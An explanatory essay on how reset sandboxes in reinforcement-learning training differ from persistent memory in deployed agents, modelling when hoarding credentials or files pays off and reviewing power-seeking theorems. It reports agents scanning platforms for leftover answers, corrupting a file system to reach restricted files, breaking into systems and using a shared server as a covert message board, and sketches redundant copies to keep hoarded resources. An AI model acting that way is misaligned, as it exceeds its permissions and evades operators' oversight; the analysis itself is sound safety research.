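# Environment Resets in Reinforcement Learning and Persistent State in Deployment

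## How training wipes state and deployment keeps it

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by using tools. It runs commands on a computer, edits files and calls other programs, then uses the results to choose its next step. Developers train agents largely by reinforcement learning. The agent attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make behavior that scored well more likely. Between attempts, the training system usually replaces the agent's computer with a fresh one, so any password, file or machine the agent gained in one attempt is gone in the next.

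Deployed agents, by contrast, often have storage that persists between tasks, which their operators provide so that they can build on earlier work. This makes the agents more useful, but it also makes acquiring resources more valuable, because a password obtained in one task may still work in a later one. AI safety researchers have long worried that capable agents would gather resources because resources help with almost any goal. If training erases everything an agent gains before the agent can use it in a later task, the agent may never have learnt the value of keeping resources. That could make it safer, or the agent could just learn this later.

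### Terms

An *episode* is one attempt at a task, from a starting state to an end, followed by a reward. NVIDIA's *Stateful Environment*, a tutorial for people who build training environments, gives a minimal example. The system sets a counter to 3, and a user asks the agent to add 2 and report the value. The agent calls one tool to raise the counter and another to read it. Then the grader checks the stored counter and gives a reward of 1 if it is 5, otherwise 0.

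A *rollout* is the record of what the agent saw, what it did and what reward it got in one episode. Papers also call the record a trajectory and the episode a trial.

The *reward* is the number that scores the episode. For coding agents it often comes from running tests on the finished work, and it can be as crude as pass or fail.

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers that determine how it responds. Training consists of changing them. In reinforcement learning, a "policy" is the rule that picks an agent's actions. A language-model agent's weights determine that rule, so researchers call them "policy weights".

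*Credit assignment* is the rule by which the learning algorithm decides which actions a reward should strengthen. *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a system for training coding agents, uses a common rule. The agent makes several separate attempts at the same task, and each attempt gets a score A = (r − m) / (d + δ), where r is its reward, m is the group's average reward, d is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and δ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two attempts out of four pass, the passing ones get about +1 and the failing ones about −1. The algorithm then makes what the model wrote in the passing attempts more likely and what it wrote in the failing attempts less likely. If all four get the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Arctic-SWE* that when the software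 around a model helps it past a malformed command and the attempt goes on to pass, training reinforces the malformed command too. Training would also reinforce making an unneeded copy of a password during a passing attempt. Under this rule, the *credit span*, the stretch of time over which later rewards count towards strengthening an action, is a single episode.

A *reset* returns the environment to a fixed starting state between episodes but does not undo changes to the weights. *Persistent state* is anything outside the weights that an agent changed and that remains in a later episode or session. Persistent state that several runs can read or write, such as a common file store, is also *shared state*. *Acquisition* means gaining generally useful resources, such as credentials, files, computing power or access, beyond what the current task needs. The *survival probability*, s, is the chance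 that an acquired resource is still usable after one task boundary, so a perfect reset sets s to 0.

### The life of a training sandbox

Agents in training work inside sandboxes. A sandbox is usually a container, a walled-off group of processes with its own file system on a shared operating system. Otherwise it is a small virtual machine, which imitates a whole computer and separates the agent more strongly from its neighbours. Du and colleagues write of LEGO-RL that "every trial runs in a fresh, isolated sandbox". *DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes the platform on which the Chinese company DeepSeek has trained and tested its agents since its V3.2 model. One unit of that platform serves about 3 million sandboxes on a typical day, and a single job may request 32,000.

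Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a Python library. The platform first puts together a file system. DSec does this by stacking read-only layers: a base image with the operating system and, for example, a particular version of Python, then a workspace with the library's code and its dependencies, then toolkits such as the program that connects the model to its tools. It adds an empty layer on top that the agent can write to. The agent sees one ordinary tree of folders. When it edits a file, the change goes into the top layer, and the layers underneath stay unchanged so the next sandbox can reuse them.

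The agent then works in turns. In each turn, the model writes a command, the sandbox runs it, and the output goes back to the model. The agent might search the code, install a package, start a local database to reproduce the fault, edit two files and run some tests. Liu and colleagues cap an attempt at 100 turns. In a one-week sample that Huang and colleagues took in early 2026, the median container lasted 17.4 minutes, though one in a hundred ran for more than three hours.

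State persists throughout an episode. Edits stay in place, the installed package remains available, the database keeps running, and later commands depend on them. Acquiring something can therefore still help the agent within the same episode. For example, a credential it finds at turn 10 can help it at turn 40, and if the tests then pass, credit assignment reinforces the step that acquired the credential. The reset at the end of the episode prevents the credential from helping in a later task.

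Grading usually happens as soon as the agent finishes. In LEGO-RL, a verifier runs on the final state of the repository and assigns a reward of 1 or 0. Du and colleagues hide the project's version history while the agent works, since it can reveal grading information, and restore it when the verifier needs it.

The sandbox is then removed. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, each attempt starts from a saved snapshot of a small virtual machine, the task's tests run inside that same machine, and the system destroys it when the attempt ends. In DSec, the caller stops the sandbox, or the platform reclaims it when its time-to-live runs out, in case nobody remembered to stop it. The host machine then frees its local resources, including the disk space that held the writable layer, so the two edited files, the package and the database are all lost.

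The rollout and its reward are kept after the environment is wiped, because the trainer uses them to compute the scores and update the weights. It then sends the new weights to the servers that run the model. In systems such as Arctic-SWE, these updates follow a separate schedule from the wiping and happen while other attempts are still running, so an attempt can begin under one version of the model and end under a later one.

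Building everything anew for each attempt would be slow, so the platforms reuse much of what they need. DSec keeps its read-only layers in a file system shared by the whole cluster, and each host fetches only the parts that a sandbox reads. LEGO-RL also streams its images from shared storage, and it mounts the agent's own software read-only instead of installing it each time. These shared files carry nothing from one attempt to the next as long as the agent can't write to them. DSec also pauses sandboxes mid-attempt. When another job takes over the processors that run the model, DSec saves the sandbox's state and resumes it later, so the episode takes longer but remains separate from other episodes.

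Other arrangements in DSec do let leftovers from one session reach the next. Short jobs, such as compiling a program, run in existing containers that the platform reuses, with only what Huang and colleagues call "best-effort cleanup" after each job. DeepSeek also has agents build training environments. A building agent sets up a sandbox, the platform saves it as a snapshot, and later training episodes start from that snapshot, so one agent's work becomes the starting state for many others. To keep the answers out of the snapshot, builders and trainees use separate accounts, and the system clears out leftovers before saving.

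Environments are wiped between attempts in large part to keep scores reliable. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents rather than training them, recommends starting each trial from a clean environment, because leftover files, cached data and exhausted resources can make many trials fail together for reasons unrelated to the agent. In some internal tests, Anthropic's engineers also saw their model Claude gain an unfair advantage by reading the version history from earlier trials. The same reasoning should apply to training, perhaps more strongly, since the group formula compares attempts with one another, and the comparison means little if the third attempt began with the first one's notes. Whatever protection resets give against acquisition seems to be a by-product of keeping scores reliable.

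### What deployed agents keep

Deployment can also wipe an agent's state, as training does. According to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agent service, each session starts with a fresh context, and any state the agent built up is lost when the session ends. To keep state, a customer has to attach a memory store, a collection of text documents that appears as a folder in the agent's sandbox. The agent reads and writes these documents with the same tools it uses for other files, and its changes remain after the session ends. Several sessions can share a store, and changes made in one are visible in the others. A store holds up to 2,000 documents of at most 100 kB each, so a list of passwords would easily fit.

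The agent can write to the store unless the customer chooses otherwise. Anthropic warns that if an attacker plants instructions in a web page the agent reads, the agent may write malicious content into the store, which later sessions will then read as trusted memory. The warning concerns outside attackers, but later sessions would also trust anything the agent wrote there on its own initiative. However, the service keeps a permanent version of every change, so an operator can check what each session wrote.

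Other developers also offer ways to preserve an agent's state. OpenAI's *Enabling Long-Term Agent Memory with Oracle AI Agent Memory* (2026) shows programmers how to connect an agent to a database so that it can carry findings and decisions from one session to the next. Temporal, whose software keeps long-running programs going through crashes, tells developers in *OpenAI Agents SDK integration* that their agents will survive restarts of the processes that run them and can work for extended periods without losing state.

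Customers seem to benefit from memory that persists across sessions. In a testimonial in *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, Anthropic's announcement of the feature, a customer credits it with speeding up document checking by 30%. A testimonial is weak evidence for that figure, but the mechanism is clear. The agents recorded common problems once and could recognise them when they came up again. Keeping a credential between sessions would save work in the same way.

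The table follows four resources through both settings. The column on deployment assumes an agent whose operator has given it lasting storage.

| Resource | What ends its life in training | What ends its life in deployment | How it could help gain more |
|---|---|---|---|
| A credential (password, key, access token) | The reset deletes the agent's copy. If the credential belongs to a service inside the sandbox, it dies with that service; if it belongs to an outside service, it works until it expires or its issuer revokes it. | Expiry, or revocation by its issuer. The agent's copy stays in storage until someone deletes it. | It opens accounts and machines, which may hold further credentials. |
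| A file (script, data, downloaded tool) | The writable layer disappears with the sandbox. | The agent or the operator deletes it. | A working script saves the effort of writing it again, and data can include addresses and keys. |
| A running process or machine | The sandbox stops, or its time limit runs out. A missed cleanup can leave it running. | The operator shuts it down, the money for it runs out, or it crashes and nothing restarts it. | It supplies computing power between sessions and can wait for an opening, such as a new login. |
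| A note in memory | The agent's context and its sandbox both end with the episode. | Someone edits or deletes it. | It can tell a later session where a credential, file or machine is and how to use it. |

The credential differs from the rest because a reset destroys only the agent's copy of it, and the issuer decides whether it still works. Willison records in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI had to start revoking credentials after its agents' break-ins of July 2026. Deleting a sandbox would not have invalidated them. The survival probability of a credential to an outside service therefore depends on whether the credential remains valid and whether some record of it reaches a later session. Training with resets normally keeps the record from reaching a later session but does not affect the credential's validity. Lasting storage allows the record to carry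 over.

Each resource an agent keeps can also make the next one easier to get. For example, an agent that keeps a company's website running might come across a key to the company's cloud account and copy it into its notes, even though it doesn't need the key for its current job. A week later, another session could read the note, use the key to start a server for a slow task, and find two more keys in the account's storage. With perfect resets, copying the key would have had no benefit after the first session.

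### What a reset leaves untouched

Resetting the environment doesn't undo changes to the weights, since changing them is the purpose of training. A habit that earned reward in one episode carries over into the next, even though everything it produced is gone. Facts can in principle carry over the same way. Every sandbox for a given task starts from the same image, so a password in the image is always the same, and an agent that keeps earning reward by using it could learn it without ever writing it down. A perfect reset makes this easier, if anything, because it keeps the password constant. Such knowledge isn't persistent state as defined above, but it could have a similar practical effect if the agent later encounters the same password in deployment.

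Shared services also keep running when a sandbox is reset. Sandboxes often connect to outside machines, such as mirrors, which are local copies of public software package collections, and the platform keeps logs of what each sandbox does. DSec sets network permissions separately for each task, and agents have given its engineers reason to do so. Huang and colleagues report that agents scanned the network for mirrors they could reach and searched the platform's files and logs for leftover answers. After the engineers restricted access to protected files, one agent tried to get at their contents by swapping the data of two files at a low level. This corrupted the file system's records and forced the file system to shut down.

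The agents in these reports were looking for material that was already there. Finding what somebody left behind can help an agent within the present episode, so ordinary credit assignment can teach it to look. Leaving something behind for a later attempt helps only later, and whether training can teach that is a much harder question. Both use the same channels, however. If a shared service accepts writes, anything an agent stores on it can outlast the sandbox it came from. In May and June 2026, OpenAI trained agents that should have worked in isolation but had access to the same internal package server, which they turned into what Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) calls an improvised message board.

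State can also persist in a platform's own records. DSec lets authorised agents, as well as people, create subprojects with a share of the parent project's computing quota and grant permissions within them. Each subproject remains subject to the parent's limits. Because a subproject is an entry in the platform's management system rather than a file in a sandbox, it presumably stays until somebody removes it.

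The effects of an agent's actions beyond the developer's own machines also survive a reset. Destroying a container doesn't recall an email, close an account that the agent opened or cancel the lease on a rented server, which keeps running with its own disk and files. DSec and LEGO-RL both restrict what their sandboxes can reach over the network, and that restriction, rather than the reset, protects against this kind of persistence.

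### A difference of degree

The survival probability s varies with the resource and the system, and is only roughly predicted by whether the agent is in training or deployment. An agent that runs on Anthropic's service without a memory store loses its session state, much as an agent in LEGO-RL does. A deployed coding agent that runs each job in a throwaway container and returns only a corrected file has an s close to 0 for almost everything it touches. Some developers deliberately train agents on state that carries over from task to task, and state can also carry over by accident during training.

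*Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way the accident happens. Sandman is Amazon's sandbox service for training, and it created 3.1 million sandboxes for 122 training runs of coding agents in two weeks. When the program that requested a sandbox cancels the request or times out, the sandbox may keep running with nothing to shut it down, so Sandman remains responsible for cleanup after the caller has gone. If one cleanup in ten thousand failed (a rate chosen only for illustration), those two weeks would have left 310 sandboxes running. An orphaned sandbox matters for acquisition only if a later agent can reach it, though, and most would probably be unreachable.

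The counter in NVIDIA's tutorial can also fail silently. The system stores each counter under a session number. Suppose two episodes use the same number, and the programmer chose a command that sets a starting value only where none exists. If the first episode left the counter at 5, the second also starts at 5, because the command to set it back to 3 does nothing. The agent correctly adds 2, reaches 7, and gets a reward of 0 because the grader checks for 5. NVIDIA recommends a command that always overwrites the old value, but acknowledges that its own example code still contains the other one. Here the leftover value hurts the agent in the second episode. If the leftover were a finished piece of work, training would reward that agent for work it hadn't done.

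Does wiping the environment keep an agent from learning the value of acquisition during training? If so, what does the agent do once its gains last? And does training on shared or persistent state remove any protection that wiping provided?

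## When acquiring a resource pays

Resets can hide from an agent the value of acquiring a resource only if acquiring it has value. The small model below illustrates when it does. Its numbers are invented, and it is not a published result.

### A small model

Suppose an agent faces a series of tasks, each with a reward of 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. During the present task it can make a detour to acquire something useful, such as a login to a company's cloud account. The detour lowers its chance of passing the present task by c. In every later task the login raises its chance of passing by g, as long as the agent still has it. The login survives one task boundary with probability s, two with probability s², and so on. Over n later tasks, the expected net payoff is

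−c + g(s + s² + … + sⁿ)

With a perfect reset, s is 0 and so is everything in the brackets. The payoff is then −c, no matter how useful the login would have been or how many tasks follow.

Suppose c = 0.30 and g = 0.05, so the agent gives up 30 percentage points now for 5 points in each later task. Acquisition is then worthwhile only if the sum in brackets exceeds 6. If s = 0.95, the agent has recovered 0.287 after seven later tasks and 0.320 after eight, so acquisition is worthwhile if there are at least eight later tasks. If s = 0.5, the sum never exceeds 1, so the agent recovers at most 0.05 of its 0.30, however many tasks follow. With unlimited tasks, the sum approaches s/(1 − s), and acquisition is worthwhile whenever s exceeds c/(c + g), which here is 6/7, or about 0.857.

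The threshold depends heavily on c. Copying a password that is already on the screen takes one command, so c might be 0.001 rather than 0.30. With the same g, the threshold falls to about 0.02, so copying would be just worthwhile in the long run if the reset missed the copy one time in fifty. An imperfect reset therefore protects much better against acquisitions with a high c than against those with a low c.

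The agent may also be able to change s. Suppose a file has an even chance of surviving each boundary, and the agent keeps three copies in places that fail independently, replacing any lost copies during the next task. At least one copy then survives each boundary with probability 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875, which is just above 6/7. An acquisition that never pays with one copy pays with three, if the copies cost nothing. (This doesn't work for losses that hit every copy at once, such as the revocation of a password.)

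### Gains that grow

One key can lead to others, so suppose the gain grows by 10% with each later task, from 0.05 in the first to 0.055 in the second, and so on. At s = 0.95, each term in the sum is then 1.1 × 0.95 = 1.045 times the one before it, so the expected gain rises from task to task even though the agent might lose everything at any boundary. In this model, the gain compounds when it grows faster than the risk of loss shrinks it, which requires s to be above 1/1.1, or about 0.909.

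| Survival probability s | Fixed gain: pays from | Fixed gain: net payoff after 20 later tasks | Growing gain: pays from | Growing gain: net payoff after 20 later tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | never | −0.30 | never | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | never | −0.25 | never | −0.24 |
| 0.8 | never | −0.10 | 19th later task | +0.01 |
| 0.9 | 11th later task | +0.10 | 7th later task | +0.52 |
| 0.95 | 8th later task | +0.31 | 6th later task | +1.19 |
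| 1 | 7th later task | +0.70 | 5th later task | +2.56 |

Growth makes no difference under a perfect reset and hardly any at s = 0.5. It makes a large difference at high survival probabilities, where small changes in s also matter more. The growth has a limit, because an agent that already passes 60% of its tasks can gain at most 0.40 per task, and the growing gain would exceed that at the 23rd later task. The model also assumes that the agent loses its whole stock at once. If its keys come from different places, losing one leaves the others, and the stock may last longer than any single key.

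Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares published a model related to this one in 2015, which the philosopher Thorstad describes in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024). Their model divides the universe into regions, and over a fixed number of time steps an agent decides how much of its resources to spend in each. Spent resources can yield new ones, and unspent resources carry over in full, which amounts to s = 1. They find, roughly, that the agent doesn't mind draining a region it is indifferent to, and prefers to drain a region whenever the resources would do more for its goals elsewhere.

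### Repayment before the reset

Even if a reset removes a resource at the end of an episode, acquiring it can help the agent before then. Suppose an attempt can last 100 turns, and the agent can spend five of them finding a login to an internal package store. The task doesn't require the login, but having it saves one turn in every ten from then on. An agent that has the login by turn 10 saves nine turns over the remaining 90, a net gain of four. If it only gets the login by turn 60, it saves four turns, a net loss of one. The agent breaks even if it gets the login with 50 turns left. The grader doesn't reward saved turns directly, but they make the agent more likely to finish before it reaches the limit.

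In longer episodes, more acquisitions have time to make up for their initial loss. Recovering part of that loss within the episode also means the resource doesn't have to persist as reliably afterwards for the acquisition to be worthwhile. If the loss from the detour is 0.30 but the login raises the chance of passing the same task by 0.25, the net loss is 0.05. With g still at 0.05, the threshold for s falls from 0.857 to 0.5.

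### What the power-seeking theorems prove

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) study a more general form of the question: for how many possible goals is it worth gaining the means to do more? They treat the agent's world as a Markov decision process, which has a finite set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for being in each state. The agent multiplies a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy earns the highest possible total of these discounted rewards.

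They define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. For a state x,

POWER(x) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V(x) − R(x)]

where V(x) is the best discounted total the agent can get from x, R(x) is the reward at x itself, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(x) leaves out the reward for where the agent already is, and the factor in front keeps the number finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay, or move to one other state and stay there, has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two.

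The theorems rest on counting. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates this with the video game Pac-Man. The player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and get either an apple or a cherry. If the three outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order, there are six possible orders. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four, so most orders favor staying alive. This doesn't require assuming that the agent values survival, because staying alive leads to two of the three outcomes.

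Turner and colleagues prove that, at any discount rate, if the options after one action include a copy of the options after another (the same structure with the states relabelled), the first action is optimal for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions. They acknowledge that exact copies are hard to find. Their broader result is that when γ = 1, so that only long-run average reward counts, optimal policies tend to end up in the part of the environment that offers more ways to carry on indefinitely. A terminal state offers only one, because it leads only back to itself. Researchers often represent shutdown as a terminal state, so the optimal policy avoids it for most reward functions.

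Turner and colleagues conjecture, but don't prove, that agents accumulate resources when γ is close to 1. They also show that an action leading to more power isn't always the better choice. In one of their small environments, one path leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3, yet the path to less power is optimal with probability 2/3.

At a discount rate of γ = 0, the agent looks only one step ahead, so extra options further on are worth nothing to it. In the small model, discounting each later task by γ turns sᵏ into (γs)ᵏ, which has the same effect as a higher chance of loss. With s = 0.95 and γ = 0.9, the product is 0.855, just under 6/7, and the acquisition that came out ahead from the eighth task on now never does. With γ = 0 the payoff is −c, exactly as under a perfect reset. So in the model, an agent that can't keep anything looks the same as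 one that doesn't care about later tasks. If the resets stop, only the agent that cares about later tasks has a reason to hoard.

At γ = 1, by contrast, a one-off cost disappears from the average, so a cost of 0.30 would not deter the agent. But a login with a fixed gain and s = 0.95 brings in at most 0.95 in total over endless tasks, which also disappears from the average. The broadest theorem is about where the agent can stay permanently, and it is of little use for analyzing a temporary advantage.

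The result for γ = 1 can also be applied to resets, although the paper doesn't do so. Suppose every episode ends with a return to the same starting state, whatever the agent has done. An agent that holds a password and one that doesn't will both soon be back at the start, with the same long-run patterns of behavior open to them, so the two states have equal power. One of those patterns may be to get the password again in every episode, if it brings enough reward before the reset to justify the effort. But if the agent can leave a copy on a server that the reset doesn't affect, new patterns become possible, and some reward functions will favor them. If an episode instead ends in a terminal state, every path leads there, so the agent gains nothing by avoiding it unless it can delay the end.

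Turner and Tadepalli drop the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. They call a way of making decisions *retargetable* if changing its settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. They prove that if each setting that makes the agent choose death corresponds to several different settings that make it choose survival, then most settings lead to survival, whatever decision method the agent uses. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the agent dies only if the number is 1. A rule that picks death whatever its settings is not retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

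Turner and Tadepalli's main example, the adventure game *Montezuma's Revenge*, is close to a case where acquiring a resource is useful within the same episode. The player starts in a room with a key and can leave the room to find swords, torches and other items. They consider an agent that plays for 1,000 steps and is rewarded only for the final screen. Far more final screens are possible outside the first room than inside it, so most reward functions over final screens make the agent leave, even if nothing persists after the episode.

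However, the agent must be able to find the way out. DQN, an early deep-learning algorithm for Atari games, explores too poorly to leave the first room, whatever the rewards for items. Changing those rewards probably can redirect Go-Explore, a later algorithm. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable and will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power. Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár have since extended the approach to trained agents.

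### Thorstad's objection

The theorems became popular partly because they seemed to support a much larger claim, that advanced AI agents will probably try to take power from humanity. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that they don't support it. He separates three claims: that some things would help with a wide range of goals, that many intelligent agents would pursue those things, and that they would pursue them far enough to disempower humanity permanently. He points out that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. A positive payoff in the small model likewise shows only that a resource would help.

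On Thorstad's reading, Turner and colleagues mostly prove something about avoiding shutdown and only conjecture the step from there to gathering resources. He also constructs a case called Dreamland, in which a large network of harmless states replaces the single shutdown state. The agent counts sheep in these states and can never leave the network. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If one accepts this, developers could easily fix the danger by offering agents a Dreamland. Alternatively, one could object that a sensible agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike. Thorstad sympathizes with this objection but points out that accepting it means giving up the counting of states on which the theorem depends.

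His most general complaint is that we can learn little about any actual agent by counting shuffled goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. A shuffled version of him with those values swapped can be defined, but he could not easily have turned out that way. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of things he could do to her increases the number of shuffled versions that favor crime, but doesn't make him more likely to be a criminal. Training similarly selects some goals over others. Turner and colleagues partly concede this, noting that designers usually try to specify good reward functions, but they add that it may still be hard to find ones that don't encourage harmful power-seeking.

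For resets, the gap between wanting resources and overthrowing humanity matters fairly little, because the resources in question are passwords, files and servers. One can expect an agent to copy a password without expecting it to take over the world. The complaint about shuffled goals matters more, because we can't infer from a count over all possible reward functions what agents learn from thousands of coding tasks with a reset after each one.

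Thorstad's more optimistic argument is weaker. He asked GPT-4o whether it would infect every human with tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refused for good moral reasons. He argues that language models' moral understanding is a reason to doubt that their goals will go badly wrong. But a model's answer to an ethical question is limited evidence of what it will do when it has a reason to break the rules during a task. For example, the OpenAI agents that carried out break-ins in July 2026 could presumably have explained why break-ins are wrong.

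### Tarsney's reply

The best reply is Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), which responds to the earlier version of Thorstad's critique and to the philosopher Dmitri Gallow. In Tarsney's model, an agent makes a series of choices, interrupted by chance events, until it reaches a final outcome. The model doesn't assume rewards at every step. At each point, the agent has a set of *lotteries*, the probability distributions over outcomes that it could bring about from there. It has more power when that set is wider.

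Tarsney considers a choice between two positions, where one offers every lottery (probability distribution over outcomes) that the other offers, as well as lotteries that differ slightly from those in every direction. He proves that an agent that maximizes expected utility will almost certainly choose the position with more options, whatever its goals, so long as it prefers some outcomes to others. It will even accept a small enough risk of a bad outcome to get there. He suggests that money, energy and computing power can widen an agent's options in this way, although he admits that treating them as useful for every end takes some idealization.

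This explains why an agent might accept the cost c. It also fits the case of a perfect reset, where nothing the agent acquires widens its options in later tasks, so a maximizer would accept the cost only for what it can use before the reset.

Tarsney acknowledges that his result is limited because many positions can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's goals. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them and make the other two equally likely. In another, it can give any one of them a probability of 3/5 and leave the others at 1/5 each. An agent that likes two outcomes (worth 1 each) and dislikes the third (worth 0) expects 1 from ruling out the bad one and only 0.8 in the other position. An agent that likes just one outcome expects 0.5 from ruling out one of the others and 0.6 from making its favorite more likely.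 Most real choices involve trade-offs of this kind. For example, an agent that hunts for a login has less time for its task.

He expects his results to be most informative about agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, and much less informative about agents that compete with many other parties, for whom seeking power is risky. An agent looking for keys in a company's cloud account is in the second group. He does not calculate how likely an agent is to seek power when its odds are poor and it has much to lose by failing, and leaves that to future work.

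Tarsney's argument seems right within its scope, which includes the small model. If a resource lasts and helps, an agent that maximizes its success over many tasks has a reason to give something up to get it. This doesn't answer Thorstad's point about training, because neither the theorems nor Tarsney's proofs establish whether training with resets produces such an agent.

### What the model leaves out

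The small model overstates the benefit of acquisition because it leaves out upkeep. In practice an agent might have to renew a key, pay for a server or check that its notes are still correct. If upkeep subtracts 0.02 per task for as long as the resource survives, the gain falls from 0.05 to 0.03. The threshold for s then rises from 0.857 to 0.909, and at s = 0.95 the agent comes out ahead only from the 15th later task instead of the eighth.

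Detection can matter more. Suppose an agent with a stolen login has a 5% chance of getting caught in each later task, and the penalty equals the reward for one whole task. The expected penalty per task is 0.05, which exactly cancels the gain, so the agent never makes up for what it gave up to get the login. An agent that is caught would presumably also lose the login, which lowers s. Operators can therefore remove the incentive to acquire resources without wiping anything, if they look often enough and the agent responds to penalties. In training, however, a grader that checks only the finished work imposes no penalty for an unneeded copy of a password, unless the copy breaks a test.

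The agent in the model also weighs advantages and disadvantages and takes the better option. A real agent might refuse a resource that would benefit it because it objects to taking what it wasn't given. Tarsney allows for this and notes that if an agent could have a strong enough aversion to seeking power, no resource is certain to attract it. He adds that if we know nothing about the agent, an attraction to power is as likely as an aversion. Developers do know something about their agents, though, and can train them to stay within their permissions. Conversely, an agent that picked up the habit of copying passwords in training might keep it even where copying never helps. A benefit that arrives only in later tasks can shape what an agent learns only if the learning algorithm credits it to the action that produced it.

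## How a learning algorithm registers payoffs from later episodes

A resource can last into later episodes without the learning algorithm giving any credit for it. Developers decide what persists by choosing what to delete between tasks, and they separately choose which rewards count towards which actions.

### Four combinations of state and credit

| | Credit stops at the end of the episode | Credit extends to later episodes |
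|---|---|---|
| The environment resets | The agent learns acquisitions that repay their cost before the reset. Most coding agents train this way. | Nothing the agent gains in one episode affects the next, so later rewards add noise and teach nothing about acquisition. |
| State persists | The agent can learn to use what it finds, but training doesn't teach it to leave things for later. | The agent can learn to acquire resources for later tasks if they bring in more than they cost. |

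A missed cleanup or a writable server is enough to make state persist across episodes, so persistent state with episode-only credit is the combination most likely to arise by accident. Resources the agent acquires in one episode can then increase its reward in later ones, but the algorithm doesn't teach it to pursue that later reward, because it credits actions only with reward from the same episode. If a developer later extends credit to later episodes, the agent can start learning to acquire resources even though its environment hasn't changed.

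### How GRPO compares attempts

The formula introduced earlier, which scores each attempt against its group's average, comes from *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO). *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematical problems, introduced GRPO to save memory and computation. PPO, the method it replaced, trains a second model of similar size to estimate the expected reward, and strengthens actions that lead to more reward than estimated. GRPO uses the group's average instead of that estimate, so it doesn't need the second model.

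Suppose an agent passes half its tasks. As in the small model above, a detour to get a login lowers its chance of passing the current task by 0.30 and raises its chance on each later task by 0.05. In a large group where half the attempts take the detour, those attempts earn 0.20 on average and the others earn 0.50. The group's mean is 0.35 and its standard deviation is about 0.48. Attempts with the detour therefore score about −0.31 on average and the others about +0.31, so training makes the detour rarer.

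The result is the same if the login persists and every attempt at the next task starts with it. Attempts that go straight to work now earn 0.55, and attempts that make another detour earn 0.25. The mean has also risen by 0.05, so the gap is still 0.30 and the scores hardly change. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that only the comparison within the group matters, so a resource that helps the whole group equally cancels out. If a leftover file solved the task for every attempt, all would earn the same reward and score zero. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025), a recipe for training reasoning models, discards such groups and keeps only those with at least one right and one wrong answer.

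Sharing within a group makes acquisition even less attractive. Suppose eight attempts run side by side, and one finds a login early and puts it in a folder that the others can read. The finder earns 0.20, while the attempts it helped earn 0.55. The algorithm compares the finder with those attempts, and the gap between them grows to 0.35.

Unlike leaving a leftover, using one helps in the same episode. If a login is already in the folder and half the attempts look there, those attempts earn 0.55 and the others earn 0.50. Their average scores are about +0.05 and −0.05, so training reinforces looking in the folder. The reason the login was there doesn't matter; an earlier agent may have saved its working files in that folder for convenience. Training can therefore teach an agent to search habitually for leftovers without teaching it to leave them on purpose. This is consistent with the behavior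 of the DeepSeek agents that searched their platform's files and logs for old answers.

GRPO can strongly discourage time-consuming detours on easy tasks, because dividing by the standard deviation of a group's rewards gives more weight to groups in which most attempts have the same outcome. If seven of eight attempts pass and the eighth fails because it spent its turns searching for a login, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each.

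An acquisition that only slightly lowers the chance of passing has an effect that is hard to detect in training. If copying a password lowers that chance by 0.001, it would take about two million attempts with copying and two million without before the gap in pass rates reached twice its standard error. In smaller samples, which group passes more often depends largely on luck. Training with credit confined to the episode would therefore do little to remove a model's existing habit of copying passwords. This kind of training protects least against the acquisitions that need the least later benefit to be worthwhile.

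### Credit over a chain of tasks

Now suppose the developer has the algorithm compare whole chains of tasks instead. State persists throughout each chain, and the reward is the average over its tasks. An agent that gets the login in the first task and never loses it has 0.20 expected passes on that task and 0.55 on each later one. Over seven tasks, that adds up to 3.50 expected passes, the same as for an agent that never takes the detour. Over eight, it adds up to 4.05, compared with 4.00 without the detour, so getting the login yields a higher expected reward.

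The advantage at eight tasks is only 0.006 per task, which is small compared with the random variation in passing or failing. About 6,000 chains of each kind would be needed for the advantage to be twice its standard error, compared with about 90 at 20 tasks. An algorithm might therefore not learn acquisition from chains just long enough to make acquisition worthwhile, but could learn it quickly from somewhat longer chains.

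Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents*, trained language-model agents by crediting actions for rewards in later episodes, although for a different purpose. Their agent gets up to three attempts at the same puzzle or shopping task. The environment resets to the same state before each new attempt, but after a failure the agent writes a reflection on what went wrong and keeps it, along with a record of the attempt. An action's return, the total reward that counts towards it, includes rewards in its own episode plus a discounted share of rewards in later ones. With the default discount of 0.6, success on the second attempt counts 0.6 towards the agent's actions in the first, and success on the third counts 0.36.

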